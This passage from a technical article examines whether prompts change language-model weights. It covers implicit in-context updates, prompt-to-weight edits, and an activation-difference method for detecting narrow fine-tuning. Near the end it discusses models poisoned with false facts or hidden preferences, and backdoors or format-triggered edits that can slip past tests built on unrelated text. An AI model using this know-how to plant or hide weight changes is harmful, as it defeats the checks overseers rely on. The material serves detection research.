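Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight updates would give the same output, so the formula doesn't reveal a single hidden change that the model makes. They also note that, in theory, the last layer's weights could absorb the whole context. They chose small updates spread across the layers because these are easier to interpret and calculate. They acknowledge that the equivalence doesn't show that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

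The theorem applies to every prompt, and even to a network with random weights. A bread recipe has an implicit update just as a prompt about gravity wells does, so the existence of an update isn't evidence that a particular prompt reorganizes the model.

Dherin and colleagues also describe the implicit updates as a kind of learning. The update changes with each token added to the context, and they write this sequence of changes as gradient descent, the usual method of training. They concede that this is partly a matter of algebra, since any sequence of added changes can take that form. Simple regression tasks provide better evidence. With a simplified form of attention and suitably chosen weights, the implicit update is exactly one step of ordinary gradient descent. In a trained transformer, the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as real fine-tuning on the same examples.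 So processing examples can affect the next answer much as training would, but the effect lasts only while the examples are in the context.

### Turning a prompt into one reusable edit

A researcher could actually change the weights by calculating an edit and saving it. To replace a prompt, that single edit has to work for many tokens.

In the toy example, the sum of the two edits works for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose a third token has the input (1, 1), which the context moves to (1, 2). The correct output is (1, 4), but the combined edit gives (2, 4). No single edit fits all three tokens. The edit with the smallest squared error is off by a third in the first coordinate of each output.

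In general, a single weight edit can reproduce the context's effect exactly only if W·(a' − a) is a linear function of a. With few enough tokens, an exact match is almost always possible, just as a linear probe can fit arbitrary labels on a small training set. A saved edit therefore needs testing on new inputs.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for the best compromise. They ran Gemma 3 1B on example inputs with and without an instruction, recorded the attention outputs and calculated two things for each layer:

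```
v = average of (a_i' − a_i)
M = the matrix that minimizes the sum of || M·a_i − W·(a_i' − a_i) ||²
```

The vector v is a difference of means, as in many steering experiments, and M handles the part of the effect that depends on the input. They then built both into the weights and removed the instruction:

| Task | Accuracy with the instruction or data in the prompt | Accuracy with edited weights instead |
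|---|---|---|
| Multiply three single-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a French word | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up entries in a new 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |
| The same, with differently worded questions | n/a | 42.7% |

The translation scores measure similarity of meaning, not exact matches. The arithmetic result is slightly optimistic because Mazzawi and colleagues tested the edit on 20 new examples after each of ten steps and reported the highest score. The last row shows the main weakness, which is that the edit depended heavily on the wording of the questions used to make it. Mazzawi and colleagues acknowledge this overfitting. They conclude that such edits are "native mechanisms" of how transformers encode instructions, but this is too strong, because building a working replacement for a prompt doesn't show that the model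 normally works that way.

An outside test by Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, was less favourable. It used the method to replace worked examples on 12 classification benchmarks. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 78.6% with the examples in its prompt, 73.5% with neither the examples nor the edit, and 70.8% with the edit alone. But the edit raised Gemma-2-27B's score without examples from 82.2% to 84.7%.

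Woo and colleagues did better by editing the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads. This edit raised the Llama model's average to 80.7%, higher than the model scored with examples in the prompt, so it must have done more than copy the prompt's effect. Woo and colleagues fitted the edit on additional questions with answers, which may have supplied information that the prompt lacked.

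### Edits that depend on the wording

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had frontier models write the edits. Each frontier model received the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 16 examples of a simple task, such as giving a word's opposite. It could run Qwen up to 50 times but couldn't train it.

In its completed runs, Claude Fable 5.1 changed a median of 8,512 parameters, about 0.002% of the model. The edited model averaged 88.5% with no examples in its prompt, compared with 89.3% for the original model with all 16. In most of the runs that Skianis and Likas annotated, the editors mainly measured how the examples shift the hidden state at the last prompt token and wrote this shift into the weights. The comparison somewhat favors the editors because they already knew the tasks and added examples of their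 own.

The edits worked much less well when the prompt's format changed. The editors had seen queries that began with "Input:". With a question-and-answer format, accuracy with the Fable edits fell to 13%, while the original model with examples in its prompt still scored 89%. The reason is visible in the sparsest edits, which used a few MLP units that respond to the prompt's format and then add the task's vector. A new format doesn't activate those units.

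When Skianis and Likas showed the editors four formats and told them their edits would be scored on all four, average accuracy across the formats rose from 32% to 78%. But accuracy on the original format fell from 93% to 84%, and the median edit grew to 8.7 million numbers. A prompt adapts to new wording more easily because the model recomputes its effect each time.

Skianis and Likas also tried a saved version of Dherin and colleagues' rank-one update. It averaged 13% across the six tasks, with 59% on capital cities and zero on translation and both arithmetic tasks. The update's formula is exact for one token, but it can work poorly as a permanent edit. Skianis and Likas tuned only its layer and strength, so a better version might do more.

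Another approach is to train a separate network to produce the edits. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) introduces a network that takes a context as input and, in less than a second, produces a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices that modify the model's weights. Training this network in advance takes a lot of compute, and each new target model needs its own network. *Internalizer* (2026) aims to reduce that compute by training the network on small models before moving it to a much larger one. In all these cases, the change lasts because separate software calculates and stores it.

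### Traces of real weight changes

A stored weight change can affect the model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the change. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had been fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary texts and compared the hidden states at a middle layer for each of the first five tokens:

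```
d(t) = average over texts of [ h_tuned(l,t) − h_original(l,t) ]
```

They then applied the logit lens and Patchscopes to this average difference, and also used it for steering. They call the whole method the Activation Difference Lens. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the method produced words including "Culinary". For another model, which had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The input texts were not chosen to bring up these subjects.

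Minder and colleagues tested how informative the readings were by giving them to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent identified the broad subject in 91% of cases when it had the readings and could ask the models five questions, compared with 39% when it had no readings but could ask 50 questions.

The method works because these models overfit. Their training texts were all about the same subject, so the models could reduce their training error by representing that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the hidden states along d with its value in the original model, the tuned models became worse at predicting their training texts.

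Broader training left much weaker traces. Ordinary chat training left little or nothing the method could detect, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data mostly removed the signal. A clear trace is therefore good evidence that the weights have changed, but the weights can also change without leaving a detectable one.

### A fresh-context test

To tell the activation level from the weight level, a researcher has to vary the prompt and the weights separately. Let x be some unrelated text, p the prompt, θ the weights before a conversation that uses p, and θ' the weights after it. Four sets of hidden states are possible:

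| | Text alone | Prompt followed by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | h(x; θ) | h(p + x; θ) |
| Weights after | h(x; θ') | h(p + x; θ') |

The context changes across each row, and the weights change down each column. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's two questions and Fay and colleagues' password changed only the context, so both gave comparisons within a row. The Activation Difference Lens compares models with different weights in the same context, within the left-hand column.

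A lens or probe applied to one context can't show whether the context or the weights produced what it finds. In the worked example of the implicit update, the matrix outputs (1, 2) both when the context has moved its input to (1, 1) and when someone has removed the context and edited the matrix instead. Any lens or probe that receives only (1, 2) must give the same result in both cases. Dherin and colleagues' theorem extends this equivalence to whole layers, so even a perfect reading of one token's hidden state couldn't settle a claim about the weights.

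The decisive test compares h(x; θ) with h(x; θ'), the hidden states for the same text x under the weights before and after the prompt. The researcher records hidden states on a set of unrelated texts, runs the prompt, then records them again on the same texts in a new context without the prompt. The new context must have the same system prompt as before and no conversation history or saved memories. If the weights haven't changed, the hidden states should be the same, and any effect that existed only in the earlier context will be gone.

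Graphics processors can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the researcher should also measure this variation by repeating the recording before using the prompt. Testing a copy of the model fine-tuned on a narrow subject would also help. If the test doesn't detect that known weight change, then finding no change after the prompt is only weak evidence that the prompt left the weights unchanged.

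The choice of test texts also matters. The sparse edits in Skianis and Likas's study responded to a particular format and usually left the model's predictions on ordinary text almost unchanged. A test on random web pages could miss these edits, as well as a backdoor that needs a password. With access to the parameters, the checksum avoids this problem because it covers every weight and doesn't depend on test texts.

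Users of a closed model cannot see the weights or hidden states, so they can only compare answers. They could ask the same questions in many new chats, with memory turned off, from accounts that had used the prompt and accounts that never had. If the answers changed over time, the cause would be hard to identify, because the provider may have updated the model.
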